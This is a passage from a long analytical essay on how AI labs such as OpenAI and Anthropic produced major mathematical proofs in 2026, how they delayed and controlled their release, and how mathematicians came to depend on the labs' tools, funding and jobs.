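Anthropic's delays are even less clear because the company often refers to its internal models only as versions of Claude. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eleven days before Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so he could have used it to finish the proof. But *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026) quotes him as writing that he and Claude had worked together "in recent months". He must therefore have done much of the work with earlier versions, public or internal.

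Anthropic also seems to have kept some models back after releasing Fable 5.2. According to *Math*, AIAIAI.FYI's list of news headlines, the company announced at the start of December that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic may have done that work before November.

One test gives an idea of the gap outside mathematics. On 3 November, OpenAI reported that a "newer internal model" had scored 0.875 on BenchCAD 2.0, an engineering test that includes rebuilding mechanical parts in three dimensions. GPT-6 Astra, then its public flagship, scored 0.594 at its highest setting. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the scores in *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026), and added that some developers had already noticed the name "gpt-6.2-astra" in their usage records. If that was the model OpenAI had tested, outsiders got access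 to it two weeks later.

These delays suggest that the public is usually one to three months behind OpenAI's best model. Open-weight models are further behind. A three-month lead is far shorter than the years of unmatched discoveries that would count as an extraordinary power over knowledge. But OpenAI published hundreds of further results within a month of the Navier–Stokes proof, so even a short lead can be enough to solve many of the best problems first.

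### Which labs have the capability

Anthropic also has internal models that can settle major problems. The start-up Physical Superintelligence used one to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Claude can also work for long periods with little help. Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents wrote the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with humans contributing only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional comments on priorities. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous result from either lab, though he may have used a public model for some or all of it.

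The two labs also overtook each other on the zeta function. In August, Anthropic's research version of Claude raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line. Anthropic said the result was a by-product of asking the model to tackle the Riemann hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* observed that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof than a week earlier. OpenAI published its stronger result, on where zeros can lie, 57 days after Anthropic's. Alpöge announced a proof of the whole hypothesis 45 days after that.

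According to Williams, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes on 20 November, 73 days after OpenAI published its proof. They had the advantage of knowing OpenAI's solution, but they had also been working in the area for longer. Neither side kept a lead of more than two or three months on either problem.

This is partly because each lab reacts to news about the other. OpenAI started its September effort after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Sam Altman said the rumours concerned Anthropic's models and added, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The rumour was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved only the forced Euler problem, but it led OpenAI to a real proof within five days. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone with AI agents to find it. A lab that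 wants to keep its lead on a problem therefore has to hide that it has made progress at all.

Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, wanted to exclude Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. OpenAI says it offered to release the results together and recognise the pair's priority, and that none of its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it became public. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, although its method for Navier–Stokes was similar to the pair's.

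OpenAI published most of the year's mathematical results, but it did not have the highest-ranked public model in September or November on the general index run by Artificial Analysis, a testing company. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 61 points, five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1, and also scored below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. The index covers many kinds of work, so it cannot show who leads in research mathematics.

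There is less evidence about Google. The company has reported advances in AI mathematics, but none of the best-known results of 2026 came from its models. Google may lack the capability, or it may have used its computing power for something else. Counting labs by their published theorems misses any lab that has an equally good model but has chosen not to use it for mathematics or not to publish the results.

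At least two companies can therefore solve problems of this difficulty. That fits the premise that one or two companies have a capability that others lack, but neither has kept a lasting lead over the other. The lack of a lasting lead makes Cotra's scenario somewhat less likely, but it does not resolve the mathematicians' complaint about access.

### What the published numbers cannot show

A model's success rate depends on how hard the lab's chosen problems are and how well they suit the model, and OpenAI's totals do not show how it chose the 4,000. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, almost five times the October figure. The model probably did not get much worse in between, so the difference more likely comes from the choice of problems or from what counted as a success.

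The October figures contain another sign of uneven treatment. According to Leech and colleagues, the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 problems that an AI-generated ranking lists as the most important in mathematics. Even if OpenAI tried all 500, its success rate was 18%, about twice the overall rate, though one would expect famous problems to be harder. OpenAI may have spent more computing on them, as it seems to have done for the zeta function, or a problem's rank may have little to do with its difficulty.

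Human help also complicates the comparison. In September, OpenAI's staff chose the versions of the problem, moved agents between problems and passed ideas among groups, so the 88 hours measure the combined work of the model and the staff. The October results are better evidence of what the model can do without help, because most of them came from a single prompt. However, OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten of them.

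Standard tests are no longer much use for comparing the best models. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with known answers, so even a much better model could gain only two points. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, also has a separate collection of unsolved problems. According to its *About FrontierMath* (2026), it usually tests new flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google four times on each of these problems, with up to one million output tokens per run. OpenAI's October results may have used as many as 20 million tokens each on average. A public model that fails Epoch AI's test might therefore succeed if it could use as many tokens as OpenAI's own model did.

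Giving GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 the problems that earlier internal models solved would be an imperfect way to measure the lead, because the solutions are now public. A newer model may have seen them in training or could find them online, so a correct answer would not prove that it could have discovered the proof itself. A failure would be more informative, especially if the testers allowed as much computing as the lab had used.

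Forecasters have also struggled to judge how far ahead the labs are. According to Williams, a group of forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that AI or humans would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Both Tao and the group had to rely on what the labs had chosen to make public.

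A fairer test would use new problems that outsiders choose. In February 2026, leading experts set ten research-level problems for such a test, called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts. The company could not pick the problems that suited its model, and everyone knew how many it had tried. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ran their internal and public models on such a set on the same day, with the same computing budget, outsiders could measure both the internal models' lead over the public ones and the gaps between the labs.

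## Who decides which problems are attempted and when the proofs are published

First Proof was unusual because outsiders chose the problems. For most of the famous results of 2026, the lab picked the problem, learned the answer first and decided when to tell everyone else. This is the one kind of power in this debate that mathematicians have already experienced. A lead of a few weeks is enough to exercise it, without weapons or government help.

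### From one proof to more than a hundred

OpenAI handled its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May much as a university mathematician might have. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining the argument and why it mattered. Several people outside the company therefore understood the result by the time the public heard about it.

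In August OpenAI published ten results at once. In its announcement, the company called them "a selection", which suggests that it had others and chose which to show. It also said that it routinely tests models on open research problems while developing them, so new theorems are partly a by-product of testing.

On 21 September, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics, but it gave no details of the results. The company said that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and that it was discussing how best to inform the field.

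A mathematician who read the announcement learned that OpenAI might have solved the problem they were working on, but had no way to find out. A doctoral student, who must prove something new to earn a degree, could either continue and risk wasting the effort or drop a project that might still be viable. The hundred or so solutions covered most areas of mathematics, so this uncertainty affected far more people than the results did.

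OpenAI began training the model on 28 August and published its large collection on 6 October, so it held those solutions for at most 39 days. The fear that people will spend months on problems a lab has already solved is therefore mostly about the future, when a lab might wait longer to publish. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 groups of October results, or 21%. People trying to prove one of those false statements could not have succeeded, so they would lose more from a delay than people working on a true one, who might still find a clearer proof than the model's.

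### The advisory group and its limits

AGMAI's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release these results. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the group formed after OpenAI responded to the Fields medallists' statement, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed by then. Its members are the physicist Witten and the mathematicians Hairer, Gowers, François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil and Melanie Matchett Wood. All nine work in Europe or the United States, and Hairer admits that they are not a representative sample of mathematicians.

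Hairer was answering rumours that OpenAI controlled the group. He writes that nobody outside the group takes part in its conversations and that the Institute for Advanced Study provides its legal and technical support. The members have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public, apart from what he calls the obvious confidentiality requirements. If OpenAI told the group which problems it had solved, those requirements might oblige a member to say nothing while a colleague worked on one of them.

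The group has no say over how fast OpenAI trains its models or which problems the company gives them. Hairer expected from the start that labs might ignore the group's advice or use its statements for publicity.

He gives four reasons for joining anyway. Mathematicians could hardly complain about how labs publish results if they refused to answer when a lab asked how to do better. Ignoring the labs would not make questions about credit and human understanding go away. A refusal would also have let OpenAI portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". Finally, he had supported the Fields medallists' statement, which called on the companies to address the problems urgently, and he thought it would be hypocritical to back out when one of them offered to talk.

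Jerome Buzzi, replying to Hairer's post, doubted that companies needed the advice. He wrote that they could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had wanted to meet academic standards. He thought mathematicians would do better to organise among themselves. Buzzi has a point, since OpenAI already employed mathematicians who knew how their field publishes its work. But an independent group can criticise the company in public more easily than an employee can.

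### What AGMAI asked for and what OpenAI did

AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies in about a week. It published its recommendations on 29 September. AGMAI writes that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported them, which is more than supported any alternative but may be fewer than half.

Under the recommendations, the usual customs of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks apply when a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it. The other recommendations are mainly for proofs that even the people who prompted the model do not understand. OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week later and wrote that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice.

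| What AGMAI asked labs to do | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that most scientists cannot use | Continued, on the grounds that the tests help it build tools for scientists |
| Search the literature and cite whoever first had each idea, even if the model found it independently | Set rules for citations and promised to improve them in future releases |
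| Rewrite each proof as a conventional, readable paper | Published manuscripts and promised better exposition in future releases |
| Deposit the results in a scholarly repository that no lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository while looking into community-hosted alternatives |
| For each result, name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost | Did not name the model, published prompts and summaries for ten proofs, and estimated computing use in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
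| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state clearly what is missing | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the groups and promised more |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve | Published the number of problems attempted, about 4,000 |
| Help pay for people to understand the proofs, with existing nonprofit institutions distributing the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

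OpenAI did at least part of what AGMAI asked on most points, but it did not stop testing. It defended the tests without mentioning that AGMAI had asked it to end them. A reader who saw only the company's announcement could have concluded that AGMAI approved of the whole exercise. Hairer had worried about this kind of publicity.

Lack of time is unlikely to explain the missing prompts. Dent reported that most results needed only one prompt, so OpenAI could have published the rest with little effort. It may consider them commercially valuable, or it may have thought ten examples were enough. Leech and colleagues also object that OpenAI calls its summaries "reasoning traces", although they are compressed accounts of what the model tried. AGMAI would have accepted summaries, but it wanted one for every result.

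Control of the repository matters most when a paper changes. OpenAI keeps a public history of its withdrawals and repairs, but the company decides what goes into the repository and how long it stays online. An independent archive would give each paper a permanent identifier and record every later change, whatever OpenAI wanted.

The number of attempts helps in calculating a success rate but is much less useful to someone choosing a research topic, who would want to know which 3,600 or so problems the model failed to solve. A problem that the best available model has failed to solve is probably a safer thesis topic than one nobody has given it yet.

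The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the model's architecture or training and had not described its procedure. He also wrote that nothing was known about the failure rate, which was too strong because OpenAI had published the number of attempts. His main point is that nobody outside the company can tell whether the model is a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that works only where a computer can check the answer.

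Whether the model was trained specifically for mathematics directly affects how much power it gives OpenAI. In May, the company said that the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was a general-purpose one, not trained specifically for mathematics. This is some evidence that the newer model wasn't either, but it concerns an earlier model. A month after the October release, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) still blamed the company's lack of transparency for continuing problems.

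### The local smoothing proof and the "shepherds"

OpenAI tried a different approach for its next release. Its models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October and a Lean version was ready the next day, but the company published neither until 26 October. It announced the proof and two other results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds, roughly, that for certain problems no algorithm can be much faster than trying every possibility. The other concerns quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together.

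OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still had to turn into understanding. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to study the results and advise on how to release them. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that the company had already handed the work over to them by the time of the announcement.

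The shepherds recommended a different plan for each subject, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Verge. OpenAI published the mathematics outright and left researchers to organise their own efforts to interpret it. It would put together an outside group for the computer science result. It kept the physics result private until a team of outside experts had decided how to publish it.

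Anyone OpenAI consulted about local smoothing learned of the proof up to eight days before other mathematicians. The head start was small, but the result is important. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and Hong Wang had won a Fields Medal earlier in the year partly for proving the three-dimensional case. An expert with a week's notice could have started working out further consequences before competitors knew about the proof, though nobody has shown that anyone OpenAI consulted did this.

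AGMAI objected to the unequal access and asked for immediate release. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, quoted the request on 27 October. The group said it respected the scientists OpenAI had chosen but wanted understanding to develop in the open, "with everyone given the same access". AGMAI noted that OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean version, which by the company's own account was now complete. The group therefore saw no scientific reason for further delay.

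The quoted passage does not name the result, but AGMAI probably meant the physics result, since local smoothing was already public. The same argument also applies to local smoothing, because OpenAI held that proof for a week after it had the Lean version. The company may have spent the week asking the shepherds how to publish it, which would be reasonable but unrelated to whether the proof was correct.

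Researchers who spoke to The Verge took the results seriously but were annoyed. According to IT之家, many wanted the whole community to focus on checking the results and asked why OpenAI should choose the experts in charge. OpenAI gave up some control over the timing of the physics result by letting outsiders decide how to publish it, though it had picked those outsiders itself.

### OpenAI's reasons

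The best reason for a delay is that checking takes time. OpenAI withdrew three October papers because of a sign error that a complete Lean proof would probably have exposed. Even with a Lean proof, someone must confirm that the formal statements match the original problems, and according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet done so four days after the October release. Brendan Hassett, a mathematician at Brown University, told The Verge that the Kakeya result looked well founded, but he had not yet checked the Lean proof. If OpenAI published everything immediately, outsiders would have to find more of its mistakes.

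This justifies holding back a proof for a while, but it is a weaker reason for hiding which problem the proof is about. On 21 September OpenAI could have listed its hundred or so problems and marked the solutions as unchecked. Mathematicians could then have decided whether to keep working on those problems. But some people would have abandoned a problem because of a proof that turned out to be wrong, and rival labs would have learned which problems were within reach. A rumour was enough to start OpenAI's own work on Navier–Stokes, so the company had good reason to expect that a list would help its competitors.

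OpenAI also publishes voluntarily. It could have kept the proofs secret, as companies do with much of their research, and harsh criticism might make secrecy more attractive. Mathematicians also keep unfinished work private, as Buckmaster and Alpöge did with theirs on fluid equations. But a mathematician who works in secret usually affects only the few people interested in the same problem. OpenAI held solutions in most areas of mathematics at once, so its silence affected far more people.

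OpenAI's broader claim is that its results add to public knowledge. It wrote that it wanted them to "enable further progress in mathematics", and anyone can build on a published proof without paying the company. This argument is strong for the results with Lean proofs, because a mathematician can rely on a theorem before understanding why it is true.

OpenAI also says it needs to test internal models on research problems to build better tools for scientists. This argument is stronger now that the best models get near-perfect scores on standard tests. But it does not explain why OpenAI should choose all the problems, since First Proof worked without OpenAI doing so.

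### What immediate publication would change

If OpenAI had published every proof on the day its model found it, nobody would have spent September working on a problem without knowing that OpenAI had solved it. The shepherds would have had no head start, and AGMAI would have had no reason to ask for the physics result. Faster publication would deal with these complaints about secrecy. The complaints about missing prompts and unexplained choices of problem are also about secrecy, but to answer them OpenAI would have to publish the prompts and explain its choices as well.

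Faster publication would make some other problems worse, because manuscripts would come out before anyone had searched the literature or rewritten them clearly, both of which AGMAI asks labs to do first. AGMAI acknowledges part of this conflict. It calls for formal proofs where possible, but if formalizing a paper would cause an unacceptable delay, it recommends that the lab publish the paper and state how much of it a computer has checked. It does not say how long a lab should spend on citations or exposition while other people are still working on the problem.

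Immediate publication would also leave OpenAI to decide which problems its model attempts. This control is limited, because anyone can work on any open problem, and mathematicians posed most of these questions. But a lab that gives a problem to its best model may end several people's projects within hours. A mathematician who would rather see the model used on something else can only ask the lab. AGMAI wants labs to explain how they choose problems, which would make the choice easier to criticise but would leave it with the labs.

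The Association for Human Mathematics objects to the whole practice, however quickly OpenAI publishes. It wrote in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's central request, which was to stop. It called the publication of more than 700 files at once "a demonstration of power" and denied that the release advanced mathematics. Terence Tao reposted the statement on his blog the day after the release.

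The association wants a science that "centers human understanding", a standard De Toffoli and Duede share. A proof nobody has understood has achieved little so far by that standard, even if it settles which statement is true. OpenAI came close to conceding this three weeks later when it called its manuscripts raw data.

The association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A boycott would deprive the company of advisers and shepherds, and of the credibility that well-known mathematicians give it. It would probably have less effect on the number of new proofs, because the model needed little human help for most of the October results. If OpenAI kept publishing, mathematicians would still have to read the papers but would have given up one way to influence how the company releases them.

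## How mathematicians become dependent on the labs

The boycott the Association for Human Mathematics called for would be hard to sustain, because many mathematicians already use the companies' models, and some receive money from the companies or work for them. A mathematician depends on a lab if turning it down would mean giving up research or a job they could otherwise have. The more mathematicians depend on a lab, the less their objections threaten it.

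Mathematicians who depend on a company's tools are also exposed to its other interests. In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge found that OpenAI was competing with them while they were using its tools.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Buckmaster and Alpöge built on several years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed fluid flows that break down when an outside force acts on them. Those forces were rough, but the Millennium problem requires a smooth one. With extensive help from language models, Buckmaster and Alpöge made the force smooth for three related systems, including the Euler equations. They believed they could do the same for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity, but had not finished checking that proof.

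Alpöge works for Anthropic, but Buckmaster describes the project as a personal collaboration that involved neither man's employer. Buckmaster paid the bills for his group's tools, including a large one from OpenAI, out of his research funds. The two men put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex.

| Date (2026) | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Obtain the Euler result | |
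| 22 August | Verify it in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Starts training its internal model |
| 1 September | | Sets the model to work on the Millennium problems |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails an OpenAI mathematician about the rumours | The mathematician asks for details and offers computing |
| 5 September | | Finds the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI twice | Tells him about the proof |
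| 8 September | | Publishes the proof |

OpenAI and Buckmaster give different accounts of what the company knew at the start. OpenAI points to the rumours about two Millennium problems, while Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to the company. He also says OpenAI staff eventually agreed that they had sent the first prompt after receiving such information.

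Both accounts could be true, since a rumour is a kind of information, but how detailed the information was matters. A rumour that somebody has solved a problem encourages others to try it, while a tip about forced flows would also have shown OpenAI where to look.

Buckmaster was suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else working on forced flows. But the official description of the problem accepts four possible answers, and two of them involve a smooth outside force. Agents working through the different versions of the question could have reached forced flows without a tip.

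Comparing the proofs does not settle the matter either. Sam Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", according to Axios, but his colleague Sébastien Bubeck called the Navier–Stokes methods similar. Even close similarity would be weak evidence of copying, because both sides could have learned from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work. Buckmaster wrote that he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data.

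By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI offered either to publish its proof the day after the pair published theirs, or to let him write up the Navier–Stokes result alone and credit the internal model. He declined both. He alleges that when he threatened to make the conversations public, Bubeck answered, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster, a professor, went public anyway, but a postdoc hoping for a job at OpenAI would have had more to lose.

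The pair then published sooner than they wanted. Buckmaster had hoped to spend weeks turning the model's proofs into readable papers, but he ended up apologising for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop".

### Unpublished work in a lab's tools

A company could learn from a customer's unpublished work if an employee or an agent looked at the customer's files, or if the company trained a model on them. OpenAI denies that it looked at the pair's data while working on the proof. It considers it unlikely that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out.

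De-identified data is data from which a company has removed names and other personal details. Removing these details protects a patient's medical record better than it protects a mathematician's draft. A draft without Buckmaster's name would still contain his idea, which a competitor could use.

The pair had their Euler result 13 days before OpenAI began training the internal model, early enough that their drafts could have been in the training data. There is no evidence that they were. Checking would require searching that data, and OpenAI controls who can do that.

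According to Axios, OpenAI does not by default train on its enterprise customers' prompts or the answers they get. People with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out of training. A careful mathematician can therefore reduce the risk of their work being used for training, but has to trust the company that the setting works. Working without the tool would be safer, but could mean being beaten to a result by someone who uses it.

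### What the Fields medallists asked for

Three days after OpenAI published its proof, 25 Fields medallists issued their statement. Tao (2026) published the text with all their names, including his own, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

The signatories argue that a famous problem is useful mainly for what people learn while trying to solve it. A human proof usually brings new methods, which other mathematicians discuss and simplify until students can learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also choose problems to develop a student's skills. If companies solve problems mainly to show how good their models are, the field gets the answers without much of this learning. The signatories add that rushed announcements leave too little time to cite earlier work, which raises questions of plagiarism.

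News coverage can also neglect earlier work. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Baker wrote that the Navier–Stokes solution felt like a loss to him, partly because much of the coverage did not mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

The statement is strongly worded but contains no specific demands. The signatories want mathematicians, companies and society to address the issues urgently, but they do not ask companies to stop working on open problems, share their models or keep customers' drafts out of training. They also write that the effect on mathematics will depend largely on "the humans in control of this new technology", which comes close to admitting that mathematicians are no longer in charge.

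More than 3,000 mathematicians had signed the Leiden Declaration by August. It makes recommendations to mathematicians, organisations and governments, and asks companies to meet the standards of academic research, according to the University of Edinburgh. The Next Web reported that it also calls for public computing as an alternative to the companies' systems.

The medallists had written their statement in about a week, which may explain why it was so general. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, still criticized it in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published on a group blog about AI and mathematics. He wrote that nobody should have expected companies to share mathematicians' goals. He also thought the medallists had missed a chance to change how universities reward people. Departments have counted papers for decades, so he found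 it strange to blame machines for producing papers efficiently.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees with much of the letter but not with its ranking of understanding above solving problems. He thinks some mathematicians, including himself, care about understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. The disagreement weakens the field's bargaining position, since a company can always find respected mathematicians who welcome part of what it is doing.

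### What early-career mathematicians said

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three researchers at MIT, published a survey in October called *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. They first planned a small questionnaire for a letter to their department, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey. The questionnaire spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions answered it anonymously.

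Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives these results:

| Subject | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a couple of months earlier | About 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenured job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

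Many people pay for these tools even though they dislike them. DeepTech reports that more than 60% of respondents pay for AI subscriptions themselves, and about 17%, or some 46 people, pay $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro. It attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. People without permanent jobs become dependent in this way because their competitors have the tools.

Respondents also described a loss of trust. One research group shared a problem with a visitor, who agreed to work with them on it without using AI. A few days later the visitor emailed the head of the group a complete proof written by AI. Other respondents had become reluctant to discuss their current projects or to list ideas for future work at the end of a paper. The labs' tools made it much quicker to turn someone else's idea into a proof, though the labs did not directly cause every such case.

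The 70% figure does not come from a random sample of early-career mathematicians. The questionnaire passed from person to person, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer it or send it on. A random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way, but the true figure for all early-career mathematicians could be well outside that range.

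The question about staying in mathematics also measures only a change in how likely respondents are to stay. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% counts towards the 70%, as does someone who has almost decided to leave. However, nearly everyone answered before the October 6 release, and everyone answered before the Riemann proof, so the mood may have worsened since. The survey is good evidence that anxiety is widespread, but it is not a basis for predicting how many people will leave.

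Nearly 70% of respondents also worried that research money was moving to private AI labs. One compared the $40,000 a year a university might spend on a postdoc with $2,000 of computing for a professor. The comparison leaves out teaching and the need to train future professors, but a department short of money might still find it persuasive.

### Tools and computing credits

Well-known mathematicians get better access than students do. Gowers discloses that OpenAI gives him free use of its Pro models and early access to some new ones, typically a few days before release. He has never taken money from the company. OpenAI benefits too, because experts can tell it what a model does well. But the company decides who gets access, so a mathematician who values it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

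Both labs have also begun to give away access on a larger scale. According to DeepTech, Anthropic has extended a programme of free Claude credits to researchers through bodies such as the US National Science Foundation. In November OpenAI said it would expand free access to up to 200,000 researchers worldwide.

Free credits from AI companies help researchers who cannot pay for access. But researchers can spend the credits only with the company that issued them, and cannot use them to hire a student. A group that builds its software and habits around free access to one model may find it difficult to switch if the company ends the scheme. This would matter less if rival labs kept offering models of similar quality.

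### Jobs and research money

Some of the best mathematicians now work for the labs. At the ceremony where he received his Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken over*. The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. Mathematicians have long taken jobs at companies, but each move to a lab leaves one fewer expert who can judge that lab's work independently. A safety researcher may still do more good inside a lab than outside it.

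Looser ties can have the same effect. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the danger AI poses to humanity. In his introduction to *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026), Tao explained that he supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with the AI industry. His collaborations had not stopped him from criticising the companies, since he had signed the Fields medallists' statement five days earlier, but they had made him ineligible to speak as an independent expert.

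The labs also bring mathematicians together to discuss the field's future. In August, about 40 of them spent a day at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics". Bryna Kra, one of the organisers of the Leiden Declaration, also attended. The attendees were evidently not all admirers of OpenAI, but the company helped choose them.

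More money followed the 6 October release. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of science, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI. OpenAI promised $5 million plus models and computing, according to 新智元's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026). Anthropic's $5 million includes the value of computing and access to Claude. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) described the pledge as a response to OpenAI's critics.

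EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reported that the money will pay for workshops, conferences, and mathematicians to evaluate AI-produced research. These mathematicians will therefore be judging the output of companies that help pay them. The foundation manages the grants, which makes it harder for a lab to punish a critic, and AGMAI had asked for this kind of arrangement. Lean also protects the most basic judgment, whether a proof is correct, because a grant cannot make the kernel accept a false proof. Funding is more likely to influence opinions about whether a result is important or gives enough credit to earlier work.

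Lab funding could also influence what mathematicians work on. DeepTech quotes a commenter on Tao's blog who complained that $15 million would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and that most of it would go towards checking AI results and learning to use the tools. OpenAI's $5 million for the whole field is less than the $6.5 million its Navier–Stokes computation would have cost at public prices. But in a field with little money, even a small fund can draw people towards the work it supports. More than half of the survey's respondents said they would rather leave mathematics than spend their careers explaining AI proofs.

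### Whether AI opens mathematics to more people

Some mathematicians think AI could make their field less dependent on elite universities. An anonymous mathematician in the United States argues this in Proofs and Prompts' *Could AI Help Mathematics Escape the Meritocracy Trap?* (2026). A student outside a well-funded group may be able to download the same papers as a student in one, but have nobody at the next desk to explain a technique or suggest a problem. AI can fill in the missing background and answer elementary questions without making the student feel stupid.

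Alice Barbora Tumpach of Lille University in France argues in Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math* (2026) that authors often fail to cite people who lack money or connections, and that AI is good at finding the neglected papers. She was relieved when OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts, because she expected publication counts to stop mattering. She disclosed that she had no professional AI account.

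The argument is strong for someone who wants to learn existing mathematics. A public model that is a few months behind the best internal one can still explain a textbook proof, and it costs far less than a place at a famous university. Beginners are the least able to spot a model's mistakes, but without the model they may have no help at all.

The argument is weaker for someone who needs to prove new theorems to get a job. ChatGPT Pro costs $2,400 a year, which is 6% of the $40,000 the survey respondent gave as the cost of a postdoc. The subscription would be a larger share of most salaries in poorer countries. The anonymous author concedes that better-funded groups could use stronger AI to increase their advantage, and that hiring committees might rely even more on famous names once papers become easy to produce. Baker also fears that access to expensive computing will decide who can do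 the most advanced research.

Two cases from the summer show how much easier it has become to produce new mathematics with AI. In July the start-up founder Dmitry Rybin asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" and kept prodding it until it disproved a hypothesis about network flows. He needed a subscription and enough knowledge to check the answer, but no university post. The Anthropic employee whose prompts led to the August result on the zeta function mostly had to tell Claude to keep going, but that was an internal model, so nobody outside Anthropic could have bought access to it.

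## What a lead in mathematics can be used for

A lab with an internal model can prove theorems that nobody outside can prove yet. It could turn that lead into power outside mathematics in three ways. It could use a new theorem, for example by running a faster algorithm before its competitors hear of it. It could break the encryption that protects other people's secrets. Or it could apply the model's reasoning ability to fields such as physics, biology and finance.

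### What the faster algorithms save

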